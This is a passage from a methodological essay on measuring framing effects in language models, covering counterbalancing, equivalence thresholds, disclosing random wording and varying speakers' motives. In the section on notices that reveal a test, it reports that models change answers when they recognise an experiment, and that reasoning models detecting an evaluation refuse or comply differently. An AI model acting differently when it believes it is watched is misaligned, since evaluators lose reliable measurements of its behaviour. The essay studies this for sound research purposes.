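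An effect that keeps its direction through so many edits is not wording noise. Mohammadi's audit measures what a model responds to, so it can't explain why the cue backfired. The model may take "only" as a sign that someone is trying to sell the cheaper flight, which would be an inference about intent.

### Balancing topic, position and order

A framing experiment can compare the wrong things even with many runs and paraphrases. Counterbalancing means making each topic, option position and order appear equally often under every frame, so that none of them can produce a difference between frames. For example, Chandramouli and Gernand used 16 scenario texts and four limits on how many information cards a model could read. They planned 30 runs of each combination on each of six models, for a total of 11,520 choices, and analyzed 11,519.

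The first problem was that each topic in the original scenarios appeared in only one frame. The outbreak and the reserve fund had gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire had loss wording. If models are more cautious with lives than with municipal equipment, they would choose the safe option more often in the gain scenarios even if the frame had no effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote mirrored scenarios, which put each topic in the opposite frame.

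Let $s$ be the framing shift, and let $t$ be how much more often a model chooses the safe option for the outbreak and the fund than for the storm and the wildfire under the same frame. The original scenarios give a gap of $s + t$ between gain and loss wording, and the mirrored ones give $s - t$. The balanced comparison averages the two gaps, which leaves $s$. It uses 120 runs per frame and produced the no-card gaps of 27 to 79 points. Every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so topic alone can't explain the effect.

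Option position matters because a model may favour whatever comes first, or the letter A. If the safe option were always A under gain wording and always B under loss wording, a preference for A would look like a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand put the options in random order, which balances position on average but not exactly. In about a third of sets of 30 runs, random ordering puts the safe option first at most 12 times or at least 18 times. Hwang and colleagues avoided this imbalance by giving the models every scenario twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Chandramouli and Gernand also listed the cards in random order, since a model might favour those at the top.

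Finally, each run was a new conversation. If runs shared a conversation, a model that had answered the "saved" version might recognise the "die" version and repeat its answer for consistency, or it might carry over an attitude from an unrelated scenario.

Even with the frames balanced, the conditions with and without cards differed in other ways. Without cards, a model answered immediately. With cards, it first chose which ones to read, then answered in a second turn. The cards repeated the outcomes in both gain and loss terms, and most of their other content counted against the gamble. If a model made fewer risky choices after reading them, the cause could be the different format, exposure to both frames or new reasons for caution.

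### When a gap is small enough to ignore

Failing to find a statistically significant gap doesn't show that the gap is small, because a short experiment can miss a large one. In equivalence testing, the experimenter names the largest gap that would not matter in practice and concludes that the true gap is smaller only if the data rule out anything larger.

Chandramouli and Gernand set their threshold at 10 points after collecting 360 of the runs they analysed and before collecting the rest. They counted a gap as within the threshold only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and +10 points. They labelled a model "swayed" where the gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero. The remaining gaps were inconclusive. The choice of threshold affects the results considerably. Of 24 combinations of model and card limit, none had an interval wholly within 5 points of zero,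 two were within 10 and six were within 15.

A model that chooses each option about half the time would need nearly 200 runs per frame to pass such a test. With 120, it can't pass even if its observed gap is zero, because the interval extends about 13 points either way. GPT-4.1 could pass with fewer runs because it almost always chose the safe option once it had read cards.

Thresholds in percentage points can miss a framing effect when a model's choices are already close to 100%, because a large change in its underlying scores then moves its choices very little. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap over all versions fell from about 30 points with no cards to 8 points with up to four, but the estimated effect of loss wording in log-odds was −2.1 in both conditions. The cards may have pushed the model toward the safe option under both frames without changing its sensitivity to the frame. The smaller gap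 still benefits people who use the model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model's preferences depend on wording.

### Two verdicts from the same experiment

Chandramouli and Gernand also ran a pooled comparison that added the two paraphrases of each original scenario. This doubled the runs to 240 per frame, which narrowed the intervals. But the mirrored scenarios had no paraphrases, so the original assignment of topics to frames had three times the weight of the mirrored one. The verdicts changed for the two models below.

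| Model and card limit | Balanced gap (95% interval) | Balanced verdict | Pooled gap (95% interval) | Pooled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 2 cards | 10.8 (5.5 to 17.7) | swayed | 5.4 (2.7 to 9.0) | within threshold |
| GPT-4.1, 3 cards | 5.8 (1.5 to 11.6) | inconclusive | 2.9 (0.7 to 5.9) | within threshold |
| GPT-4.1, 4 cards | 4.2 (0.3 to 9.4) | within threshold | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.8) | within threshold |
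| GPT-4o, 2 cards | 15.1 (8.5 to 22.8) | swayed | 8.0 (4.5 to 12.2) | inconclusive |
| GPT-4o, 3 cards | 9.2 (4.1 to 15.7) | inconclusive | 4.6 (2.0 to 8.0) | within threshold |
| GPT-4o, 4 cards | 5.8 (1.5 to 11.6) | inconclusive | 2.9 (0.7 to 5.9) | within threshold |

The weights explain most of the difference. With two cards, GPT-4.1's gap was about zero in the original scenarios and 22 points in the mirrored ones. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 11 points, while giving the original scenarios three times the weight gives 5.5. Across all six models, 2 of the 18 gaps with cards were within the threshold in the balanced comparison, compared with 6 in the pooled comparison.

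The balanced figures measure the effect of the frame better, because only they give each topic the same weight under both wordings. But they still average over very different results. Almost all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one text, the outbreak scenario in which 400 people will die. Without the outbreak topic, the balanced gap for either model was at most 3 points once the model could read cards.

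That text had only one wording, so the experiment can't show whether the models responded to deaths in general or to that particular sentence. Paraphrasing the mirrored scenarios too would have helped answer this. Wording did matter for some models. Even with cards, GPT-4o-mini's gap differed by 35 to 48 points between versions of the original scenarios.

### The student sample

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same scenarios and cards to 198 students at Penn State University. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. There was no clear gap when they opened more cards.

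The design doesn't support the conclusion that reading more makes people less sensitive to framing. Every student answered the outbreak and fund scenarios first, in gain wording, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, in loss wording. Frame, topic and order changed together, so any of them could have produced the 19-point gap, and adding more students would not have separated their effects.

The students also chose how many cards to open, and they seem to have made less effort as the experiment went on. They opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions and 34% of the loss decisions, which came later. Tired students may therefore have made a disproportionate share of the loss decisions in which few cards were opened.

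An experimenter can't reset a person between questions the way a new conversation resets a model. The usual solution is to randomly assign people to different question orders. Half the students could have seen the loss wordings first, and each topic could have appeared in gain wording for some students and loss wording for others. Alternatively, each student could have answered only one scenario.

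### What a balanced shift leaves unexplained

Counterbalancing also gives an average preference that doesn't depend on which frame the experimenter chose. GPT-4.1's no-card choices were 100% safe under gain wording and 38% safe under loss wording, which averages to 69%. Another model could reach the same average by choosing the safe option 69% of the time under both wordings, but GPT-4.1's choices depend far more on how the prompt's writer frames the options. Anyone who publishes a balanced average should therefore also publish the framing shift.

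A shift that remains after both balancing and paraphrasing is a consistent response to the frame, but it may still come from the model inferring the requester's intent. Every gain paraphrase of the outbreak problem mentions saving people, so if that wording hints at what the requester wants, every paraphrase repeats the hint. Swapping the options or the topics doesn't remove the hint. Testing for this inference requires something like the notice about the coin toss.

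## Telling the model that the wording was assigned at random

If a model's framing shift comes partly from inferring the requester's intent, that part should disappear when the model is told that the frame was chosen by coin toss. An experimenter can test this by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but the result is hard to interpret without a carefully matched comparison.

### The two-by-two design

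Disclosure means telling the respondent that the frame was picked at random and so carries no information about the requester. For the outbreak problem, the notice might read: "A computer picked the phrasing of the options below at random. The person asking did not choose it."

Comparing this prompt with one that has no notice would not separate the effect of the notice's meaning from the effect of adding text. Extra text can change answers, as when the information cards in the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand seemed to push models toward the safe option under both frames. A better comparison is with a placebo disclosure, a notice of the same length and tone that attributes the wording to the requester: "The person asking picked the phrasing of the options below. A computer had no say in it."

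Two frames and two notices make four prompts. If $p$ is the share of safe choices, with G and L for gain and loss wording and P and D for placebo and disclosure, the estimate of intent inference is

$$(p_{GP} - p_{LP}) - (p_{GD} - p_{LD})$$

The estimate is the framing shift with the placebo notice minus the framing shift with the disclosure. Suppose that with the placebo notice, a model chooses the safe option 90% of the time under gain wording and 50% under loss wording, a shift of 40 points. With the disclosure, the rates are 80% and 65%, a shift of 15 points. The estimate is then 25 points.

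The placebo notice may strengthen the inference by drawing attention to the requester's choice. Running the two frames with no notice as well measures the shift in ordinary use. If that shift is 30 points, the disclosure has removed only 15 points of it.

A difference between two shifts is harder to measure than a single shift. With 120 runs per prompt and a model that chooses each option about half the time, the 95% interval extends about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 13 for a single shift. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 385 runs per prompt. The wording of each notice also adds noise, so the experimenter needs several versions of each.

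The shift in percentage points can also shrink when the model's sensitivity to the frame has not changed. If the disclosure only makes the model more cautious, multiplying the odds of a safe choice by 5.5 under both frames, the 90% and 50% in the example would become 98% and 85%, and the shift would fall from 40 points to 13. Calculating the estimate in log-odds as well guards against mistaking this for reduced sensitivity.

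### A model that read too much into prices

No published study seems to have used this design on a language model in its ordinary role as an assistant. The nearest experiment, in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025), varied prices to test whether models can stand in for customers in market research. Gui and Toubia took 40 grocery and household products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini, playing a customer, 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product.

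Gui and Toubia also had the model fill in facts that the prompt left out: the price the customer last paid, a competing brand's price and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. The experiment took that price from a fixed list, so it was unrelated to any of them, but the prompt did not include this information. The model's guesses would have been reasonable in a real shop, where these things are related, but they were wrong here, much like those of a participant who looks for a motive behind a randomly assigned frame.

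These assumptions probably distorted the answers. In a preregistered survey of about 1,000 Americans, people grew steadily less willing to buy as the price rose. In the model's answers, willingness to buy first rose and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, possibly because a very low price suggested a product close to its expiry date.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the difference between observing a price and setting one. An observer asks what customers do when a product happens to cost $4, a price that may also reveal something about the shop. An experimenter asks what customers would do if someone set the price to $4 and changed nothing else. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first quantity is $P(Y \mid D)$ and the second is $P(Y \mid do(D))$, where $Y$ is the purchase and $D$ the price. If the two differ, a model given the same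 prompt for both questions can answer at most one correctly, however capable it is.

A framing prompt is ambiguous in the same way. The best advice for someone who chose to describe an outbreak in terms of deaths may differ from the best advice for someone whose wording was assigned at random. An experimenter who calls a shift in the model's answers between wordings an error assumes that the model should have advised the second person, although an ordinary prompt suggests the first.

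One remedy is to state the missing facts, but this can create new problems. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival drink, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers are far less attentive. Adding personal details to the simulated customers first reduced the error, from 0.225 with 14 demographic facts to 0.097 with a score for how freely the person spends, but with 30 details the error rose back to 0.193. The equivalent for framing would be to state that the requester has no preference, which might make the model take the requester's preferences into account more than it otherwise would.

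The other remedy is to reveal the experimental design, which Gui and Toubia call unblinding. Their unblinded prompt explained that the price was drawn at random and gave its range. This cut GPT-4o-mini's error, the average gap between the model's and people's probability of buying, from 0.532 to 0.397. Unblinding reduced the error of every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. An error of 0.397 is still large, and the original 0.532 was worse than always answering "50%", which can never be off by more than 0.5.

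Disclosure was also only one of the changes. The original prompt cast the model as a customer, while the unblinded one cast it as an expert in predicting customers and added that the customer did not know about the random draw. The price range, which ran from zero to twice the regular price, also hinted at the regular price by placing it at the midpoint. Any of these changes could have reduced the error.

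To isolate the effect of disclosure, an experimenter would need to cross disclosure with the model's role and give the price range in every prompt. The role matters especially for framing because an expert who forecasts human choices accurately should predict a framing effect, even if the expert would not show one.

Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the survey answers. The error was 0.134 with blinded prompts in both training and testing, and 0.113 with unblinded prompts in both. When they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which contain no cases of a customer deciding against buying, the errors were 0.233 and 0.120. This suggests that models can use information about where data came from, although any label that distinguished the two sources might have helped as much as the statement about randomness. The survey and Amazon examples opened with the same instructions under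 the blinded prompts, but with different instructions under the unblinded ones.

### People who shifted anyway

An experiment on people matches the two-by-two design more closely. *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) describes the experiment, conducted with Craig McKenzie, in which 439 students imagined recruiting for a basketball team. They read that a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots last season and rated his value to the team from 1 to 10. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen how to phrase each player's performance, and the others read that a computer had picked the phrasing at random. The first version is in effect a placebo disclosure, and the two versions differed in little else.

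Students rated the player more highly when he "made 40%" (F = 23.68, p < .001), and the notice about the computer did not detectably change this effect. In the analysis of variance, the interaction between frame and notice, which corresponds to the two-by-two estimate, was not significant (F = 0.47, p = .50).

A non-significant interaction does not show that the two shifts were equal. If the four groups were about the same size, these F values imply that the shift was still clearly above zero under the random notice. But the data are also consistent with the notice reducing the shift by about 40%, or even 70% if the smaller of the two observed shifts was the one under the notice.

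Leong suspects that people make these inferences quickly and without noticing, so knowing that the wording was chosen at random cannot stop the inferences. In a comparison borrowed from Sher and McKenzie, a person whose mouth turns up slightly because of a nervous disorder may still look happy to a friend who knows about the disorder.

The result could have two less interesting explanations. Some students may have skimmed past the notice, and Leong reports no check of whether they noticed or believed it. Or "made" may simply sound nicer than "missed", in which case there was no inference for the notice to prevent. The second explanation is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the 2017 yoked experiment, also about basketball, reproduced a framing effect using only the inferences that other people had drawn.

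### Cases where a random draw did change answers

People sometimes respond differently when they learn that nobody intended a message. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, gave 44 German students a short description of Hans K., whose hobbies included sailing and mathematical puzzles. The students estimated the probability that Hans, who came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, was an engineer. The average answer was 76% when a psychologist had supposedly written the description. It was 40%, much closer to the 30% share of engineers in the group, when a computer had supposedly drawn the same sentences at random from the psychologists' files. Readers can normally assume that a human writer mentions only what is relevant, but they had no reason to assume this about the computer's selection.

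In the same experiment, other students read instructions that presented the task as a statistical problem. They answered 55% when a researcher had written the description and 74% when a computer had drawn it at random. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that in a statistical setting, people treat a random sample as representative and so trust it more. With 11 students in each group, the rise could be due to chance (p = .10), and the computer's version also looked different, with numbered sentences on a printout. Still, a model that reads about random selection could similarly take it as a sign of scientific quality.

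Children also seem to be sensitive to intention. In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed young children two equal rows of counters. Then either the experimenter changed the length of one row on purpose, or a "naughty" teddy bear did so, apparently by accident. Children were more likely to say that the rows still had the same number when the teddy bear had made the change. An adult who rearranges something and then asks about it seems to be hinting that the answer has changed.

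In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and measured what they inferred about it. Respondents who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States than respondents who read that it was not. The two groups' assumptions differed on all ten background questions. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract did not reduce these differences. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced them mainly on those facts and closely related ones.

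The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the outcome. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version he died and the army took over, while in the other the bullet hit his shoulder and democracy survived. Most differences in background assumptions became much smaller, but some remained. In another study, a firm allocated free childcare places by lottery, and winners and losers still made somewhat different assumptions about the firm. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that losers may have inferred that there were very few places, because the text did not give the odds. A disclosure to a model should therefore state that each wording had a 50% chance of being used.

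In these studies, chance affected the content, either which sentences the reader saw or what happened to a president, and people can reason about that deliberately. In the basketball experiment, chance affected only the choice between "made" and "missed", and a reader may respond to that choice without being aware of inferring anything. This difference might explain why disclosure worked better in some studies than in others, although the studies also differ in many other ways.

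A drop in the shift after disclosure is evidence of intent inference, provided that the notice had no other effect. If the explanation is right, though, a shift that survives is weaker evidence against intent inference, because the inference may be automatic. Something similar could happen in a language model. If people who write "missed 60%" usually go on to criticise the player, a model trained on their writing may lean toward criticism after reading those words, and adding that a computer chose the wording at random may not cancel that tendency.

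A model might ignore the disclosure when it answers immediately but take it into account when it reasons first. To test for this, the experimenter can run the two-by-two design both with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning may reduce the framing shift anyway, so the experimenter should compare the proportion of the shift that disclosure removes in each case. The experimenter could also change the speaker's incentives instead of describing a lottery, an approach that worked better in Leong's later work.

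### When the notice reveals a test

People rarely mention coin tosses when they ask for advice, so disclosing the random assignment can make a request look like an experiment. Bose shows how much this could matter. Naming the framing effect in the prompt produced a large shift in gpt-oss-120B on the disease problem. It also raised the shift on an invented scenario about a logistics failure from 2 points to 79, so the model can't simply have been repeating the published result for the disease problem. When the prompt also described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, naming the effect reversed the shift, to −32 points on the disease problem and −46 on the invented one.

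The reaction also depends on the model. Bose adapted a classic conformity experiment in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant responds. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's answer, but it did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models almost never gave the group's answer with either prompt. Bose tested framing with only one scenario of each kind, so the exact effect sizes may not generalise, but the changes are too large to ignore.

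Bose's review of other research also reports that reasoning models that detect an evaluation can become more likely to refuse a request if they take the evaluation for an audit, and more likely to comply if they take it for a hypothetical exercise. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model will always answer more carefully when it recognises a test.

If the disclosure reveals the test more clearly than the placebo notice does, the two-by-two estimate will be wrong. Suppose learning about the random draw reduces a framing shift by 25 points, but recognising a framing experiment increases it by 20. The estimated reduction would be only 5 points, and the experimenter might conclude that intent inference hardly matters.

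It should help to give a more ordinary reason for the randomness, such as an online form that words each request in one of two ways to save staff from writing it out. A third notice could say that the requester chose the wording but that something unrelated, such as the request's reference number, was assigned at random. If this notice reduces the shift as much as the disclosure does, then mentioning randomness caused the reduction, and the model's view of the requester probably didn't.

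### When the notice hints at the hypothesis

A disclosure that mentions the wording could lead a respondent to guess that the experiment is about wording and try to produce the expected result. People don't seem to do this much in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. One was a framing experiment about whether to allow a white supremacist rally, in which some people read an article that emphasised free speech.

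As in the two-by-two design, Mummolo and Peterson calculated a difference between differences, subtracting each treatment's effect among people who did not know the hypothesis from its effect among people who did. On average, this difference was close to zero. Offering participants 25 cents to confirm the hypothesis sometimes changed the results, but not consistently. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) reached a similar conclusion for 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics. They changed what participants thought the researchers wanted and used the responses to bound the possible bias, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

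These results are only partly reassuring about models. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. In the framing experiment, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share who could identify it by only 14 percentage points. A language model is much less likely to overlook a sentence in a short prompt, and Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B look like the compliance that Mummolo and Peterson did not find in people.

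An experimenter can use existing methods to measure how much the model's choices depend on what it thinks the researchers expect. Some prompts would state that the researchers expect more safe choices under gain wording, and others that they expect fewer. If the framing shift is about the same in both cases, a guess prompted by the much vaguer disclosure of random assignment is unlikely to explain a large drop in the shift after disclosure. If the shift follows whatever the prompt predicts, such a drop is much harder to interpret.

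### When the notice works as an instruction

A model might also take "a computer picked the phrasing at random" as a request to disregard the phrasing. It could then work out both the number saved and the number who die under each programme, and answer from those figures. The shift in answers between wordings would vanish even if it had never depended on inferences about the requester. This error is particularly serious for a developer, because a preference that really reversed with the wording would look like harmless inference about intent.

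People take hints about their task from how an experimenter sets it up. In a second experiment, Schwarz and colleagues varied either the person or the group in the problem about engineers and lawyers. Participants who judged two people from the same group put the probability that the second was an engineer at 73% on average. Those who judged one person in one group said 62%, and those who judged the same person as a member of two different groups said 51% for the group with 30 engineers. Participants seem to have given more weight to whatever the experimenter changed. A model told that the wording changes between respondents could also draw its own conclusion about what to do with that fact.

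To check whether the model treats the disclosure as an instruction to ignore the wording, the experimenter can combine the placebo notice with an explicit instruction to give the same answer however the options are phrased. If the shift persists despite the instruction but falls after disclosure, the model was probably not treating the disclosure as an instruction. If the instruction alone removes the shift, the model may have been doing so. Both notices should reveal the same amount about the alternative wording. If only the disclosure quoted the other frame, the prompt would describe the outcomes in both ways, which could reduce the shift without changing what the model inferred about the requester.

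### When the model does not believe the notice

Experimenters often write fictional prompts, and a model may doubt that any computer picked the wording. Partial belief should produce a partial drop. In the earlier example of the doctor, hearing "85% survive" instead of "15% die" changed a patient's belief that the new treatment was better by 33 percentage points. Suppose the patient is told that a coin toss picked the sentence but thinks there is only a 50% chance that this is true. If the treatment is better, the patient now expects "85% survive" with probability

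$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$$

and if it is not better, with probability 0.5 as before. The patient's belief then comes to 57% after "85% survive" and 41% after "15% die". The difference has fallen from 33 points to about 15, and a researcher who took the disclosure at face value would wrongly attribute those 15 points to something other than inference.

A model can repeat the notice while giving it little weight, so asking it afterwards how the wording was chosen shows only whether it registered the notice. A better test is to make the random assignment more credible. A model that can run code could read a rule matching numbers to wordings, draw a random number itself, and then receive the problem in the matching wording. If intent inference explains the shift and the model can set the inference aside, the shift should be smaller after this procedure than after a bare notice.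 If the shift stays the same size, disbelief is unlikely to be the cause, though the model could still be inferring intent automatically.

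## Changing who chose the wording and why

An experimenter can also change what a frame conveys by keeping a human speaker and varying how freely the speaker could choose the wording, or what the speaker stood to gain from it. The frame itself stays the same, so any change in the framing shift must come from what the respondent reads about the speaker. People respond more reliably to a speaker's motives than to limits on the speaker's freedom. Language models also take motives into account, but often too little.

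### What to expect from different speakers

In the invented example from earlier, a helpful doctor who is free to choose says "85% survive" with probability 0.8 if the new treatment is better and 0.5 if it isn't. Now suppose some doctors must fill in a form that asks for only one rate, either survival or mortality. Three-quarters of them give the rate it asks for, and the rest ignore the form and choose freely. An opponent, finally, gains only if the patient makes the wrong choice. For a patient who starts at 50%, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the new treatment is better:

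| Speaker | After "85% survive" | After "15% die" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful doctor, free to choose | 62% | 29% | 33 points |
| Helpful doctor, giving the rate the form asks for | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Helpful doctor, giving the other rate | 62% | 29% | 33 points |
| Opponent who picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Opponent who reverses the helpful doctor's habits | 38% | 71% | −33 points |

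When a form asks for survival rates, a doctor who gives one reveals little, because most doctors would have done so without the form. A doctor who writes a mortality rate on that form has clearly chosen the wording. A shrewd opponent of the patient would choose between the two wordings at random, because any pattern would help the patient.

If a framing shift comes from inference about the speaker's intent, it should be large when a helpful speaker chose the wording freely, smaller when the speaker's choice was constrained, and absent or reversed when the speaker is an opponent. Neither noise nor a goal that depends only on the words gives a reason to expect this order.

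### Torn labels

Leong and Craig McKenzie tested constraints on the speaker in two studies. In Study 2a, 436 students imagined a friend picking up a package of ground beef with a torn label and calling it "85% lean" or "15% fat". Some students saw a picture of the label with both figures visible. For the others, the tear had removed the figure that the friend did not mention, leaving the friend only one figure to read out. Students rated the beef as fattier after "15% fat" (F = 16.59, p < .001), and the missing figure made no detectable difference to this effect (F = 0.64, p = .42).

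Study 2b, with 381 students, added a friend who used the figure missing from the label, for example by saying "85% lean" when the label showed only "15% fat". The shift in how healthy the beef seemed was not detectably larger than when the friend read out the figure on the label (F = 0.08, p = .78), even though choosing the missing figure should have been especially revealing.

Neither study rules out a sizeable effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the Study 2a results are compatible with the tear cutting the shift by 40%, and the Study 2b results are compatible with the more revealing choice producing a shift four times as large. Students also had to notice the missing figure in a picture and work out what it meant for their friend's choice of words, and some may not have done so.

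### Partners and opponents

In Study 3, 73 pairs of students played a game. The speaker saw a target cup and a hidden cup and sent one of two messages, describing the target cup by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether the target cup was fuller or emptier than the hidden one. For the first 16 rounds, both players earned a point when the listener guessed correctly. For the next 16, the speaker earned a point only when the listener guessed wrong.

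When speakers and listeners had shared interests, listeners guessed "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" message and 33% after an "empty" one. When their interests were opposed, listeners guessed "fuller" 51% and 50% of the time, respectively. Speakers at first sent the "full" message 76% of the time when the hidden cup was emptier and 27% when it was fuller. Once interests were opposed, they sent it 58% and 60% of the time.

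Inference predicts this pattern, but the design allows other explanations. The opposed rounds always came second, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the drop. Players also learned after every round whether the guess was right, so listeners could have discovered by trial and error that the messages had become useless, without thinking about motives. And listeners could show no response on average even if some still trusted the message, because others did the opposite.

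The original 43-point gap may also come partly from matching "full" with "fuller". Leong and McKenzie ran a follow-up with 49 pairs whose interests aligned, asking listeners whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target. Speakers and listeners coordinated on the usual meaning in 40% of rounds and on its exact opposite in another 40%.

Other experiments make it more likely that motives matter. Leong describes a similar game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player set a default for another. Players accepted the default 90% of the time when interests were aligned and 58% when they were not. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people, using frames such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. Making the speaker a competitor consistently reduced the framing effect.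 It did so even when different people saw the cooperative and competitive versions, so the order of the versions can't explain the result.

Limiting the speaker's choice of frame only occasionally reduced the framing effect, mainly when the same people saw more than one version. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that competition prompts inferences about the speaker more readily than limits on the speaker's choice do. An experimenter who can run only one version of the test should therefore use an opponent as the speaker. If a framing effect persists when the speaker's choice is limited, the respondent may not have considered what the limit implied.

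### Whether models discount a biased source

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. Each model then saw another player's number, presented either as advice or as an answer it had secretly observed. Both models shifted their estimates less toward advice than toward observed answers, as people do. They also shifted them less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating. But the other player, a copy of the same model, generated its own advice, so its numbers may have been less believable when it was competing. A framing experiment avoids this problem by keeping the wording the same when the source or motive changes.

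In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the speaker systematically. Four characters, who differed in how close they were to the listener, recommended a product in return for one of four payments, which made 16 combinations. Wu and colleagues compared the models' answers with a theory in which a speaker values each outcome as

$$R = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda)R_S$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's benefit, $R_S$ the speaker's own, and $\lambda$ the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). A rational listener works backwards from the recommendation, allowing for the chance that the speaker made it for the money. Using each model's own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness and payments, the theory predicted how much each recommendation would influence it. The correlation between prediction and answer was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.33 for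 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

These correlations may make the models look better than they are, because each model judged all 16 speakers in a single conversation, which made the differences between speakers easy to notice. When Wu and colleagues instead used transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2 for all three models they tested. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations, in the best case from about zero to 0.31.

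A correlation also shows only whether a model ranks speakers sensibly, not whether it discounts them enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the discount in very small models. Each multiple-choice question included an added sentence saying that a professor, a friend, a dog or "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" thought a particular answer was correct. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the professor raised the log-odds of that answer by 3.86 on average, the dog by 2.40 and the malicious actor by 0.44. If the model would otherwise have given the answer half the time, these increases would make it give that answer 98%, 92% and 61% of the time.

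The order is right, but the last figure should not be above 50%. Guo and colleagues also described a predictor that is correct with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Its prediction should change the log-odds by

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

which is zero at $r$ = 25%, the accuracy of guessing. At that stated accuracy, Qwen's log-odds rose by 2.70 and those of Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, by 1.59. Even a predictor that was supposedly never right raised them. Both models did move away from an answer when told that a professor thought it was wrong, so they could use a hint against an answer when the prompt stated it outright. Larger models may do better, but a small model's framing shift could survive an opponent simply because the model discounts everyone too little.

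Much stronger models also have trouble in realistic tasks. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, an adviser while they looked for a safe download, a good deal or secure code. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average, from roughly 70%. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions, the models gave negative ratings on average for malicious advice and positive ratings for helpful advice. The prompts did not reveal the adviser's aim, so the study tested whether models could spot bad advice rather than how they respond to a known motive.

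The motive was easier to guess in a business setting. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, asked models to decide from sales calls whether a potential deal was worth pursuing. In 31 cases, the sales representative described a budget or timeline as acceptable when the company's records showed otherwise. The representative's optimism misled each of seven models in 87% to 97% of these cases. A person who knew how salespeople are paid would probably have wanted to check the representative's claims.

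### When the source changes the judgment for other reasons

A model can respond to a source without reasoning sensibly about it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics. Each model rated every text once with no stated author and nine more times with different stated authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the stated author was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

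In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a text supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. But if the author's nationality was evidence about the argument, it should have raised the score, because people rarely argue against their own side without a reason. To demonstrate intent inference, differences between sources must therefore follow the pattern expected from the speaker's freedom and motives.

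*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a more reasonable response. It gave models informants with identical records of correct forecasts, who credited their success either to a measuring post or to a spirit. On questions about the natural world, every model gave less weight to those who credited a spirit. Some models penalised appeals to a spirit more than appeals to intuition, while others penalised both about equally, possibly because neither offers a method that anyone can check.

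### Building the test for frames

None of these experiments gave models the same pair of equivalent frames from speakers with different motives. An experimenter could do this by having a user ask whether to accept a treatment and quote someone else's description of it. Quoting a third party keeps the user's wishes out of the comparison. If the user were the opponent, the model would have less reason to trust the wording and to please its author, and either could reduce the shift.

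One prompt would attribute "85% survive" to an independent doctor who was free to give either rate, another to a doctor whose form asked only for survival rates, and a third to someone who gains only if the patient chooses wrongly. The "15% die" prompts would be the same, except that the form would ask for mortality rates. A salesperson would be less useful than the third source, because the model can infer which choice a salesperson wants and favor the other choice under either frame. The prompts should be short, since the models in the YouTube experiment tended to track motives better in short transcripts than in long ones.

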